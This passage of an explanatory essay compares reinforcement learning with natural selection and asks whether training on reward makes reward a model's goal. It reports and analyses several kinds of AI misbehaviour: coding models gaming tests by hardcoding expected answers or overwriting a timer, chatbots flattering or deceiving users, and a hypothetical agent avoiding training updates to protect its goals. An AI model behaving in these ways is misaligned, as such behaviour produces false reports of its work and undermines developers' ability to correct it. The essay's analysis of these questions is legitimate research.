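The match with the replicator equation becomes exact under the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by the change in the probabilities, not in the parameters. Barzdukas and colleagues show that the three products are then the rates at which the probabilities change. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the rule for discrete steps, which multiplies each action's probability by exp(step size × expected return) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a step size of 0.1, the probabilities of the three actions go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.494, 0.327 and 0.179.

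A generation of selection works in the same way, except that the multiplier is the average number of offspring, so a return corresponds to the logarithm of an offspring count. Adding 100 to every reward changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels, but adding 100 offspring to every type, giving for example 101, 102 and 100, would leave them with almost the same relative fitness. Because returns add where offspring numbers multiply, an action that always returns 2 gets the same average push as one that returns 1 or 3 with equal probability. Variance, which was a problem for Brandon's formula for fitness, is therefore not a problem here.

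### Expected return as a statistical summary

The three products are averages, but a real update starts from a single sampled action. Half the time the policy takes action 1. Its reward of 1 is slightly below the baseline of 1.1, so the update changes the logits by −0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, which makes action 3, the worst action, a little more probable. The updates raise action 2's logit and lower action 3's by the amounts in the table only when averaged over many draws.

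The basic update depends only on the returns that the policy happened to get, not on the expected return. Adding a reward of 1,000 for a rare action that the policy has not yet tried would raise the expected return but leave the update unchanged.

The statisticalist reading therefore fits expected return at least as well as trait fitness. Expected return explains the trend of training as an average over possible samples, and a lucky streak that makes a worse action more probable is the counterpart of drift. But the reward function, the surroundings and the policy together cause each sampled return, and an engineer can change any of them. To raise the expected return of turning left, the engineer has to move the pad or edit the code, just as someone who wants to raise a wildebeest's fitness has to cure her parasites. A statisticalist can accept all this and still deny that expected return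 is a further cause. However, an explanation of training can't leave causes out, because the formula for the update includes the return that caused the change.

Some training methods do use an estimate of expected return in their updates. In the actor-critic methods that Hennes and colleagues describe, a second learned function, the critic, makes this estimate for each action. If someone raised the critic's estimate for turning left, training would make the robot turn left more often, even though the true expected return had not changed. So the estimate itself is a cause of the robot's behaviour, whereas no estimate of fitness affects how many calves a wildebeest has.

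### A score that somebody wrote down

"The trait spread because it was fitter" can sound circular, because the number of offspring is part of the outcome being explained. "The robot goes to the pad because training rewarded it" avoids this problem, because the programmer wrote the reward function before training began. Someone reading the code could have used it to predict the result, and the prediction could have been wrong. The explanation itself can be checked against the training log, and it would be false if reaching the pad had never earned more reward than missing it.

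The reward is also a separate number that the program passes to the update. An engineer can change the reward for a particular run from 1 to 0 without changing the run itself, and see how this affects the parameters. Nobody can do this with an organism's number of offspring, because changing the number means adding or removing offspring, so the interventionist test is much easier to apply to reward than to fitness. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, connect this with where goals come from, noting that engineers supply an AI system's reward function, whereas researchers ultimately attribute an animal's sources of motivation to evolution.

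Learned reward models make the contrast less sharp. A chatbot's reward model gives flattery a high score because the people who compared answers tended to prefer it, not because anyone wrote a rule to reward it. If a company retrains the reward model on the chatbot's latest answers, the chatbot's behaviour also affects its later rewards. This feedback loop doesn't make the definition of reward circular, because each answer is still separate from its score, and an engineer can still overwrite the score.

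The explanation becomes circular again when people infer the reward from the behaviour. Someone who has never seen a chatbot's training data may notice that the chatbot flatters people, conclude that training must have rewarded flattery, and then cite that reward to explain the flattery. This explains no more than inferring the wildebeest's fitness from her three calves and then using her fitness to explain why she had them.

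### One network in place of a population

When dark moths become more common, the genes of the surviving pale moths do not change. A neural network's actions are not separate in this way, because they all depend on the same parameters. An update that makes an action more probable in one situation can therefore change what the model does in another, where it never received any reward.

Barzdukas and colleagues first trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, on transcripts of two invented characters responding to school-level science questions. Each question was labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". "Alice" answered correctly when the label was A and refused when it was B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The trained model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning using just the A-questions and rewarded only correct answers.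 The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A-questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B-questions, although the questions were the same apart from the label. When they trained on B-questions instead, the model came to answer as Bob and failed on A-questions.

The population picture works well here even though there is only one network. Alice and Bob are like two competing types, and each one's expected reward on the training questions acts as its trait fitness. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* answering A-questions and only selection *of* refusing B-questions. In another version, the two policies were unnamed and differed in whether the model reasoned in English or Chinese. The researchers rewarded only correct answers to B-questions, which the Chinese-reasoning policy could give. The model shifted towards Chinese on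 both kinds of question, although the reward did not depend on language.

The experiment shows that training can act by selecting between policies a model already contains. It doesn't show that training usually works this way, because the researchers put both policies there themselves, and they say that natural failures may not look much like the ones they built. Shared parameters also have a partial parallel in biology, where a single gene often affects several traits, so selection for one trait changes the others too.

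### When natural selection is gradient descent

Natural selection works only on variants that mutation happens to produce, while a training program uses the gradient to calculate how to change every parameter at once. Under the right assumptions, though, the two processes have the same average effect.

Suppose a parent's genome is a list of numbers, x. It has two offspring, with genomes x + m₁ and x + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are small random mutations. One offspring becomes the next parent, and the fitter one is more likely to do so. If f is the fitness function and the mutations are tiny, the probability that the offspring with m₁ wins is roughly

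½ + k ∇f · (m₁ − m₂),

where k measures how strongly selection favours the fitter one. Averaged over all possible mutations, the step from parent to successor is

average step = 2kσ² ∇f,

where σ² is the variance of the mutations in each direction. The average step goes straight up the slope of the fitness function, though nothing has calculated the slope. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, also takes noisy steps that follow a slope on average. (It goes down the slope of an error, which is the same as going up the slope of a score.)

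This equivalence depends on six assumptions:

- Fitness is a fixed function of the genome.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers, and its length never changes.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- The population consists of one parent and its two offspring.
- Organisms don't mix their genes through sex or pass them to unrelated organisms.

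The last two assumptions can be relaxed to allow a larger population that mixes its genes, provided that every gene can eventually spread through the whole population, which rules out splitting into separate species. None of the six assumptions strictly holds in nature. Treating mutations as small is a fair approximation, since most of them are, and if some mutations are more common than others, the average step only shifts towards them. DNA is a sequence of discrete letters whose length can change, so the slope is only an approximation. The most serious failure is the assumption that the fitness function is fixed, because an organism's chances depend on its surroundings and on the other organisms in them.

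Even when all six conditions hold, the equivalence covers only the average direction of the steps, not their size or noise. In nature, mutations and the strength of selection together determine the step size, whereas an engineer can choose it. Two processes that follow the same gradient can also produce very different internal mechanisms. So the result supports the loose comparison between selection and training but can't settle whether a trained model will have a particular goal.

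Training methods called evolution strategies resemble natural selection even more closely. They make many copies of a network, alter each copy's parameters at random, score the copies and move the original towards the alterations that scored well. If raising a parameter by 0.1 gives a score of 5.2 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 4.8, the estimated slope is (5.2 − 4.8) / 0.2 = 2, so the program raises the parameter. It does this without differentiating anything inside the network. The policy gradient also depends on variation. If the charging robot never happens to reach the pad, every run returns 0, and the update has no better action to reinforce.

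### Targets that move

With fixed rewards, the replicator equation always raises the mean. In the three-action example, the mean reward of 1.1 rises at a rate of 0.49, which equals the variance of the rewards. Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" is a similar claim about fitness. In real populations, however, selection often fails to raise the mean. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their light. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other, use energy to make wood and produce less fruit than the bushes did. Some bacterial populations cycle instead. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote kill their competitors, but when only immune bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy and selection favours losing it. The antidote then becomes useless, and after it disappears, making the toxin is an advantage again.

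A reward function usually stays fixed, but the return from a behaviour can still change during training, as fitness can in evolution. In self-play, where a program learns a game against copies of itself, a trick that wins at first may stop winning once the copies learn the defence. A win still scores 1, but the trick's expected return has changed. The bacteria can be described in the same way, with "leave descendants" as the constant rule and the toxin as a temporary tactic. The better contrast between training and evolution is that a program works out who won and passes the result to the update, whereas nothing counts the bacteria's descendants and passes them the total.

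The ordinary gradient and the replicator equation also behave differently when the target moves. Hennes and colleagues tested this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if both coins show the same side. The opponent showed heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The researchers measured regret, the learner's shortfall compared with the best single choice in hindsight. For Hedge, an algorithm whose continuous version is the replicator equation, regret stayed nearly constant however long the game was. For the ordinary softmax gradient, it grew roughly as the square root of the game's length. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, it grew in direct proportion to the length.

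The same double counting that held back the fourth action causes this. By the time the opponent switched, the learner had almost stopped playing tails, and the ordinary gradient makes a rare choice more common only very slowly. Hennes and colleagues fixed this with a one-line change that skips the gradient of the softmax. Ordinary policy-gradient training can therefore be slower than a replicating population to recover a behaviour it has almost lost.

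Hamidi and Deacon raise a broader objection to treating evolution as the maximisation of anything. They argue that evolution produces new solutions as well as improving existing ones, because organisms move into unused niches and change the surroundings for others. Often an organism only has to be good enough to survive. Grass and grasshoppers can both flourish, and neither is the better solution. Training on a fixed reward tends to narrow the range of solutions instead. In Barzdukas and colleagues' simplified mixture of policies, every policy that earns less than the best eventually disappears. But engineers can also imitate the way evolution produces variety. Hamidi and Deacon describe algorithms that seek novelty or keep anything that passes a minimum standard, and some that evolve the environment alongside the agent.

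### The argument from contraception

The comparison with evolution is best known from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who make it in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter uses evolution to caution against the natural expectation that repeatedly selecting for friendly AI will produce friendly AI. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but the people it produced enjoy sex and sweet food for their own sake, and they invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. By analogy, an AI trained to be helpful may end up wanting something that only accompanied helpfulness during training.

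Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that training and evolution are the same process. *Resources for Chapter 4*, the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the difference between gradient descent and natural selection among the questions the chapter covers implicitly. Other writers think the difference ruins the argument. The list of critiques in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes an essay by Steven Byrnes against the evolution analogy.

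Some critics deny that evolution ever aimed at fitness. Suppose a breeder has 60 pale moths and 40 dark ones, and lets all the pale moths but only half of the dark ones breed. Each moth that breeds has an average of four young, all of its own colour. The pale type then has a fitness of 4 and the dark type a fitness of 2, and the pale share rises from 60 to 75 per cent. The breeder was selecting for paleness, not fitness, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly he did so. On this view, natural selection likewise favoured particular traits at particular times. It favoured people who wanted sex, wanted children and cared for them, along with much else, and most people still want these things. The critics add that people limited their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide, so the pill didn't suddenly break a link between human desires and fitness.

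Defenders of the analogy reply that natural selection doesn't favour traits arbitrarily, as a breeder may. Dark moths spread when soot darkened the trees, and pale ones spread again when the air cleared, each time because they survived better. The description "whatever helps moths survive and reproduce" covers both changes and would have predicted the second. This is a good reply, but it shows only that fitness is a useful general description of what selection favours, which a statisticalist could accept, and not that fitness was a signal the moths received.

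The same distinction matters for the claim that reward only measures the strength of an update. This is nearly right for a single return, although the return also helps decide the update's direction. But the reward function determines which actions get large returns, so its role is like that of the breeder's preference for pale moths. Fitness has no such division between a rule someone chose and the number it produces.

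The two sides also disagree about how much the human case proves. The modest version of the argument is that desires can lead to different results when conditions are no longer those that shaped them. Critics of the analogy mostly accept this. They reject the stronger claim that people have abandoned what evolution selected them for, and that AI systems will therefore depart from their training just as drastically. Defenders answer that the modest version is worrying enough, because general desires such as curiosity and the fear of death can suddenly produce actions that no ancestor took, as when people wiped out smallpox without any new desire.

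Defenders also point to sperm banks. A man could have hundreds of children with little effort by donating regularly, and many men know this, but very few donate for that reason. The example shows that someone can understand what selection favoured without wanting it. It is weaker evidence about how far a trained model will depart from what training rewarded, because sperm banks played no part in how human desires evolved, while developers can keep adding new situations to training.

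### Genomes, brains and breeders

The most serious disanalogy is that evolution shaped human brains only indirectly. It selected genomes, which build brains, which then learn from experience. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes such arrangements as two nested processes. The slow outer process depends on results such as death or reproduction, and it shapes a fast inner process that learns from more immediate signals. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls the internal signals that stand in for those results "vicarious selectors", a term he takes from Donald Campbell. For example, a bitter taste can make an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it.

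If learning during a lifetime is the right comparison for AI training, then reward corresponds to taste or pain, and fitness corresponds to whatever makes developers keep one reward function and drop another. The contraception example is then weak evidence about whether a model will pursue its reward. No brain ever received its number of descendants as a learning signal, so we shouldn't expect people to pursue that number. It would be fairer to ask whether people pursue the signals they did learn from, and they often do, as their fondness for sweet food suggests.

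Training can also have two levels. It gives a language model the ability to learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Training then plays the part of evolution, and the model may end up with stand-ins of its own. Heylighen argues that language models lack the drives for self-preservation and dominance that evolution gave animals, because their goals come from users' prompts. He is right that models have a different origin from animals, but this is not enough to show that they lack such drives. A drive could also arise because it helped a model earn reward, or because the model picked it up from human writing. Heylighen agrees that models absorb values from human writing.

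Some critics prefer to compare training to selective breeding rather than wild evolution. Dog breeders, like AI developers, choose both the traits they reward and the conditions in which the animals live. Most dogs are friendly to people, roughly as their breeders wanted, and they did not come to seek as many descendants as possible. The comparison captures developers' control better than wild evolution does, but it is less reassuring about what happens outside the conditions of training. A breeder sees only how a dog behaves, and may be selecting for something that merely accompanies good behaviour. Barzdukas and colleagues had full control over their reward and used it to favour correct answers, but their model still refused every question with the other label.

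## Whether training on reward makes reward the model's goal

People often say that reinforcement learning trains a model "to maximise reward". This can mean that the training program searches for parameters that earn a high return, which is a fair description of the policy gradient. It can also mean that the trained model tries to get reward, which is a separate claim. A chatbot that flatters users might be trying to get a high score, might want people to feel good, or might have no goal and flatter out of habit. Only the first would be reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because of what the model believes its grader rewards.

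### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that training a model on reward does not necessarily make reward the model's goal. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot picks up a can, its network processes the image of the can and the position of its arm. When the person presses the button, the training update strengthens the calculations that got the can into the bin. Those calculations didn't involve thoughts about the button, so the update doesn't strengthen any such thoughts. If the robot later learns what the button does, it may correctly predict that pressing the button itself would make it do so more often in future, but its training has given it no reason to want that.

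Turner accepts that reward could become a goal in another way. If someone eats a pizza while thinking "this will be so rewarding", the reward may reinforce that thought, and the person may gradually come to care more about reward itself. This requires that thoughts about reward already exist and help produce the rewarded action.

He first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, but corrected this in November 2022 because updates also create new computations. An image classifier, for example, starts with random parameters and has no useful detectors to reinforce. In the corrected version, he claimed that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations and shapes the network in the process. The correction makes the robot example less conclusive, since a process that can create new computations might also create some that concern reward.

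Turner also denies that a reward function represents what its designer values. Engineers often give a robot a small reward for each step towards a charging pad because it learns faster that way, even though they don't value the steps themselves. He therefore prefers to think of reward as a schedule for shaping a network. He is right about how reward works in training, but an engineer can still choose a reward function because it matches what she wants.

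Turner doesn't expect trained models to be "reward optimisers", which he defines as models that earn a lot of reward and reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such a model need not represent reward explicitly or search for ways to get it, so the definition describes a pattern of choices, as a fitted objective does, and leaves open what produces the pattern. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a policy without giving it a separate model for predicting the results of its actions.

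### What the model sees

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restated part of the essay in simpler terms. Ringer argues against the common comparison of reinforcement learning to teaching a dog to sit by giving it biscuits. The dog likes biscuits, so it learns to sit to get more. In ordinary training, Ringer says, the program uses the score to change the model's parameters and never gives the model anything like a biscuit. If the model were conscious, it would wake with no memories, do some things, fall unconscious and wake again slightly altered. Ringer suggests that a closer comparison would be asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that did.

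Ringer applies this to CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Thinking of reward as an incentive makes it seem that the agent wanted the coin and then changed its mind. There is less to explain if one thinks of reward as selection, because the reward favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally during training.

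The same change of wording separates two explanations of why a chatbot might deceive people. People may have approved deceptive answers by mistake, and training made such answers more common. Or training may have produced a model with a goal of its own, which it now pursues by deceiving people. The phrase "it lies to get reward" doesn't distinguish between these explanations, although the model has a goal only in the second.

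However, Ringer goes too far in saying that a learned goal obviously won't be "get more reward" because the model doesn't see the reward. People can want things they never observe. An author may write to please prize judges who announce the winner only after her death. She needs a belief about the judges to do this, and a model could likewise have beliefs about how its grader works.

The policy can also contain information about reward without receiving reward as an input. In many actor-critic systems, the policy shares layers with the critic, which learns to predict the return. Training on the reward then shapes the shared layers directly, and the policy may be able to get information from them about how much reward to expect. Showing that the policy had reward as a goal would also require showing that it used this information to choose its actions.

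### Why optimality theorems don't settle it

Some methods provably find a policy that maximises the return, which might seem to guarantee a reward optimiser. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with a value for each state and repeatedly applies the rule

V(s) ← the largest value, over the available actions, of r + γV(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount. Suppose a reward of 100 lies twenty moves away, the discount is 0.9, and a reward of 10 is one move away. After twenty passes through the table, the distant reward has raised the value of the starting state to 100 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5. That is more than 10, so the policy makes the long journey.

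Turner compares this to a drug on the other side of the world. If such a theorem applied to people, anyone who would find the drug rewarding enough would have to travel there and take it. It doesn't apply, because it assumes a learner that tries every action in every situation, and people, robots and chatbots don't do that. A robot that did would soon destroy itself. The theorem also concerns only what the policy does, so a policy that made the twenty moves out of habit would be just as optimal as one that planned the journey for the reward.

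A looser argument is that training selects for high reward and will therefore produce models whose goal is reward. Turner answers that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people mainly want to maximise their reproductive success. He adds that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever always accompanies it, such as the colour blue in the charging robot example.

### Systems that use reward when they act

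The argument is much weaker for systems that plan. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through possible moves and favours those with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for moves it has explored less. It estimates value partly with a learned function and partly from the results of simulated games played to the end. MuZero, a later program, searches using a learned model of the game. It is natural to say that such programs aim to win, which is what their reward function scores.

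Even so, MuZero's search uses an estimate of future reward, not the reward itself. As with the charging robot, reversing the reward after training wouldn't change how MuZero plays, but editing its learned value function would change its moves immediately. The estimate therefore functions as a represented goal, and training on reward explains why the estimate is higher for winning positions.

A chatbot can also be part of a system that searches. In "best-of-n" sampling, the program generates several answers, say sixteen, scores them all with a reward model, and shows the user the highest-scoring one. Changing the reward model would immediately change which answer the user sees, even though the chatbot's parameters stay the same. It is fair to say that the whole system optimises the reward model's score, but this doesn't show that the chatbot inside it does.

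Decision transformers take a desired return, or total reward, as an input. They learn from recordings of past runs, each labelled with the return that followed, to predict the next action. The user enters a high return to get good play, and a low one should produce the kind of play that led to low returns. The number causes the behaviour, since changing it changes the actions, but the network doesn't prefer a high number to a low one. Ringer thinks of these systems as generative models, which imitate data, and not as systems that want reward.

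### An inner algorithm that pursues reward

A stronger objection is that even a plain policy gradient can produce a network that pursues reward through its own internal calculations. Suppose a network chooses between two slot machines, where the left one pays out 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose left, and it keeps choosing left if the machines are swapped after training.

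Now suppose the network has a memory, receives its past choices and payouts as inputs, and trains through many swaps. It can learn to detect a swap. Swapping the machines makes a loss on the left four times as likely. If the network starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a swap has happened, three losses in a row raise them to 64 to 100, and a fourth raises them to 256 to 100, so it should then switch to the right. A trained network can approximate this calculation with its parameters frozen, so it can follow the reward when it moves.

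The example shows that a training method that doesn't itself plan for reward can still produce a model that does. Evolution doesn't plan either, but it produced people who plan how to win at Go. Here reward causes behaviour even after training, because it reaches the network as an input. Feeding the frozen network false payouts would change its choices, which meets the interventionist test for a cause.

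But the network received its rewards as input, and it was trained in an environment where keeping track of them increased its reward. A chatbot that gets one score after finishing its answer has no rewards to track while writing, although it may see partial substitutes, such as error messages or a user's complaints. Turner's definition is also hard to apply to the slot machines, because the only task is to get the payout, so the task and the reward never require different actions.

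### When reward and the task come apart

Critics of the essay also point out that reward and the intended task rarely match exactly. Suppose 2 per cent of a coding model's training tasks have a faulty test that correct programs fail. A policy of writing correct programs then earns an average reward of 0.98, and a policy of writing whatever passes the tests earns 1. Under the natural policy gradient with a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the ratio of the second policy's probability to the first's by exp(0.1 × 0.02), or about 1.002. If the second policy starts with a probability of 1 per cent, it reaches 50 per cent after about 2,300 updates. On this view, training should gradually select a model that understands its situation well enough to aim at reward.

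Turner replied that this explains why training should favour such a model, but not the steps by which training would produce it. He also argued that an agent's existing goals can prevent training from producing it. For example, an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, might come to a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future, it may stay out of the maze so that it keeps collecting raspberries. Training then never reinforces going for the blueberry.

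Critics answer that an agent able to foresee the update could also foresee the reward, and would go and get it. But this follows only if the agent ranks its options by predicted reward, which is the point in dispute. An agent that ranks them by the number of raspberries would foresee the reward and still stay out of the maze. In Turner's story, though, the agent must understand its own training and keep its chance of wandering into the maze close to zero, which seems unlikely early in training.

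The critics are right that faulty tests give an advantage to a model that departs from the intended task, and that this happens through ordinary training updates. But a model can gain this advantage by aiming to pass the tests, without aiming for the reward that follows.

### Specification gaming

By 2025 coding models were often caught cheating on tests, for example by writing a program that contained the expected answers instead of computing them. Many people called this "reward hacking" and took it as evidence against Turner's view. He replied on 19 December 2025, according to *Reward Functions*, an index of posts on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place.

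His reply separates two kinds of behaviour that Dario Amodei and colleagues had grouped under the same name in 2016. Specification gaming means earning high reward through an unintended solution to the task, whatever the motive. Reward optimisation means trying to raise the reward for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always outputs the largest possible number. Typing in the expected answers is specification gaming. It shows that the model found a way to pass the tests, but it doesn't show why the model used it, since a model might do this because it wanted to pass tests or only because it had picked up the trick in training.

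The boundary between a reward function and its inputs isn't always clear. In one case, someone asked a model to make a program run faster, and it overwrote the timer so that the program appeared to take no time. One could call the timer part of the reward function, or an input to it, like a camera. The second description seems better, but either way we can't tell from the model's action whether its goal involved the timer, the task or the score.

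A model may write "to get higher reward, I should do X" while reasoning, but this doesn't settle whether reward is its goal. Turner lists four readings: the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in the text it learned from. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or value reward for its own sake.

He withdrew one of his 2022 arguments, which was that a system would learn about reward too late for it to become a main goal, because other goals would already have formed. That may hold for a robot that starts with no prior knowledge. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may be there from the start, and training can reinforce them. This removes much of the support for his prediction in the case of chatbots, since his example of the rubbish-collecting robot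 was convincing largely because the robot had no such thoughts.

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Besides the point about language models' knowledge, he thinks developers could easily produce it on purpose by instruction or training, and that models may act out a stereotype of clever AI that always wants reward. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously, and he has said what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a trained system that

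- chooses more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and across varied tasks;
- does so after standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so;
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored scores or deceiving the process that assigns them.

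A second, stricter prediction is that reinforcement learning alone would make reward the model's goal. For this to be true, the same result would also have to appear, for instance, in a model that had never read about AI.

Committing to a threshold makes the claim much easier to test, but the last condition is harder to apply than it looks. Typing in the expected answers also deceives the scoring process, yet Turner counts it as specification gaming. The difference between specification gaming and reward optimisation matters for explaining the behaviour, because the two kinds of model would respond to different interventions. For example, telling a model that a bug will record a zero however well it does should change the behaviour of a reward optimiser, but not of a model whose only goal is to pass the tests. Some of Turner's critics think the difference hardly matters in practice, because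 a model that games every specification behaves like a reward optimiser until it gets a chance to overwrite the score.

### Goals that earn the same reward

Suppose a coding model could have any of three goals, and the easiest way to pass a sound test is to write a correct program. Training may then never have distinguished between models with different goals.

| Goal | With sound tests | With a faulty test | With sound tests and a score it can overwrite |
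|---|---|---|---|
| A correct program | Writes a correct program | Writes a correct program, which fails | Writes a correct program |
| Passing the tests | Writes a correct program | Writes whatever passes | Writes a correct program |
| High reward | Writes a correct program | Writes whatever passes | Overwrites the score |

If training uses only sound tests, a model can earn full reward whether its goal is to write a correct program, pass the tests or get high reward. Faulty tests put the first goal at a disadvantage, but the other two earn different rewards only if the model has a chance to overwrite its score, which developers try to prevent. When the goals earn the same reward, something else must determine which of them, if any, the model ends up with. One candidate is what the network has already learned, because networks tend to learn faster when they can build on what they have.

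Even "high reward" can mean more than one thing. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), distinguishes a model that seeks reward on the whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward, from one that seeks the return on its current action. The return at step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Language models often get a single reward, R, at the end of an episode. Every earlier reward is 0, so without discounting (γ = 1) the return Gₜ equals R at every step. If a model drafts a program, checks it and submits it for a reward of 1, each action has a return of 1. Seeking the return on any action is then the same as seeking the episode's reward, so no amount of such training can favour one goal over the other.

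With discounting, a model that seeks the return on its next action can choose differently from one that seeks the undiscounted reward on the episode. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the model can finish in three steps for a reward of 0.9 or in six for a reward of 1. The return on its next action is 0.9² × 0.9, or about 0.73, for the short route and 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, for the long one. A model that seeks the return therefore takes the short route, while one that seeks the undiscounted reward takes the long one.

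### One word for two jobs

A similar ambiguity arises when philosophers use reinforcement learning to understand people. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the name "puzzle of reward" to the double demand that reward be both a learning signal and a person's aim. The signal's job is easy to illustrate. In temporal-difference learning, an animal changes its estimate V(s) of a situation's value by

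δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s).

A mouse whose estimates all start at zero hears an unfamiliar sound and then gets cheese, which has a reward of 1. The prediction error, δ, is 1, so the mouse learns to expect something good when it hears the sound.

If a mouse's aim is the reward signal itself, its best possible life would be pressing a button that produces the signal. People generally regard such a life as a disorder, and they don't seem to pursue science and love merely to get such signals. One could instead identify reward with achieving the goals people acquire, such as proving a theorem, but acquiring a goal looks like learning, and on this theory learning already requires a goal.

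De Font-Reaulx proposes that the mind pursues a hidden quantity, "basic value", and uses reward signals as evidence to estimate it. Similarly, light on the retina gives a person evidence about how far away a tree is, but the person perceives the tree's distance, not the light. On this view, pressing the button to get reward would be like deliberately creating an optical illusion.

Evidentialism is a proposal about people and animals, and a policy-gradient update doesn't require anything like it. The update changes a network's parameters whether or not the network estimates a hidden value or wants reward. But evidentialism shows how a learner could depend on a signal throughout training without aiming at it. On this view, the signal can also be misleading. If a person's basic value were healthy eating and sweetness were her only signal of it, she would learn to overrate sugar without ever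 aiming at sweetness.

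## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about an objective

Training on reward leaves open which goal a model has, or whether it has one. An observer might try to find out by inverse reinforcement learning, working back from the model's choices to a reward function that those choices would maximise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They meant the method for teaching a machine a skill from demonstrations and for finding out what a natural system is maximising.

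Finding out what a system is maximising is harder than copying its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a machine can learn to copy an expert even if the inferred reward isn't what the expert wanted. Explaining the expert's behaviour requires the right reward.

### Too many rewards fit

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy then earns a total of zero and is therefore optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reader's summary of Ng and Russell's paper, explains that requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one excludes this reward but still allows functions arbitrarily close to it. For example, a function that gives a millionth of a point for whatever the policy does, and nothing for anything else, meets this requirement.

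Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb. They preferred reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin, and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes, they penalised large rewards so that most situations would get a reward of zero. These preferences let the observer choose a usable answer, but they are assumptions about what reward functions look like, not evidence about the agent being observed.

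### Paying in advance

Some reward functions look different but always lead to the same choices. Suppose a robot in room A can leave by an exit for a reward of 4, or go to room B for no reward and from there to a goal for a reward of 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going to B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the 4 for leaving, so the robot goes to B.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an engineer can change such a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. She assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

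γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the reward for every move. Let Φ(B) be 10 and let Φ be 0 everywhere else. Reaching B now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and going from B to the goal earns 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0. The exit still earns 4. The robot compares 9 with 4, as before, but it now gets the 9 on reaching B instead of waiting for the goal.

This works because the added terms cancel. Going to B adds 0.9Φ(B), and leaving B subtracts Φ(B) one step later, when the discount has reduced it to 0.9Φ(B). If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(A) remains, which is the same for every route out of A. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* derive the general version, in which the best achievable return from every action in a situation s falls by the same amount, Φ(s). Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from potential shaping and multiplying by a positive number, any change to the rewards can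 alter the best policy in some environment.

Engineers use shaping to guide a learner towards a distant goal, but careless shaping goes wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it earned reward for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away. Under potential-based shaping, it would have lost that reward when it moved away again.

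### Closing a door

A third function gives 9 for reaching B and nothing afterwards. It agrees with the shaped function on every move the robot has made and on the exit. The two differ only if the robot has to wait at B, which it has never done.

| Function | A to exit | A to B | B to goal | Each step of waiting at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Shaped | 4 | 9 | 0 | −1 |
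| B-only | 4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose someone locks the door between B and the goal, so that a robot in B can only wait there. Under the original function, going to B is now worth nothing, so the robot should take the exit. Under the shaped function, each step of waiting earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so waiting forever is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10. Going to B is therefore worth 9 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0, and the robot should again take the exit. Under the B-only function, going to B still earns 9, so the robot should go there.

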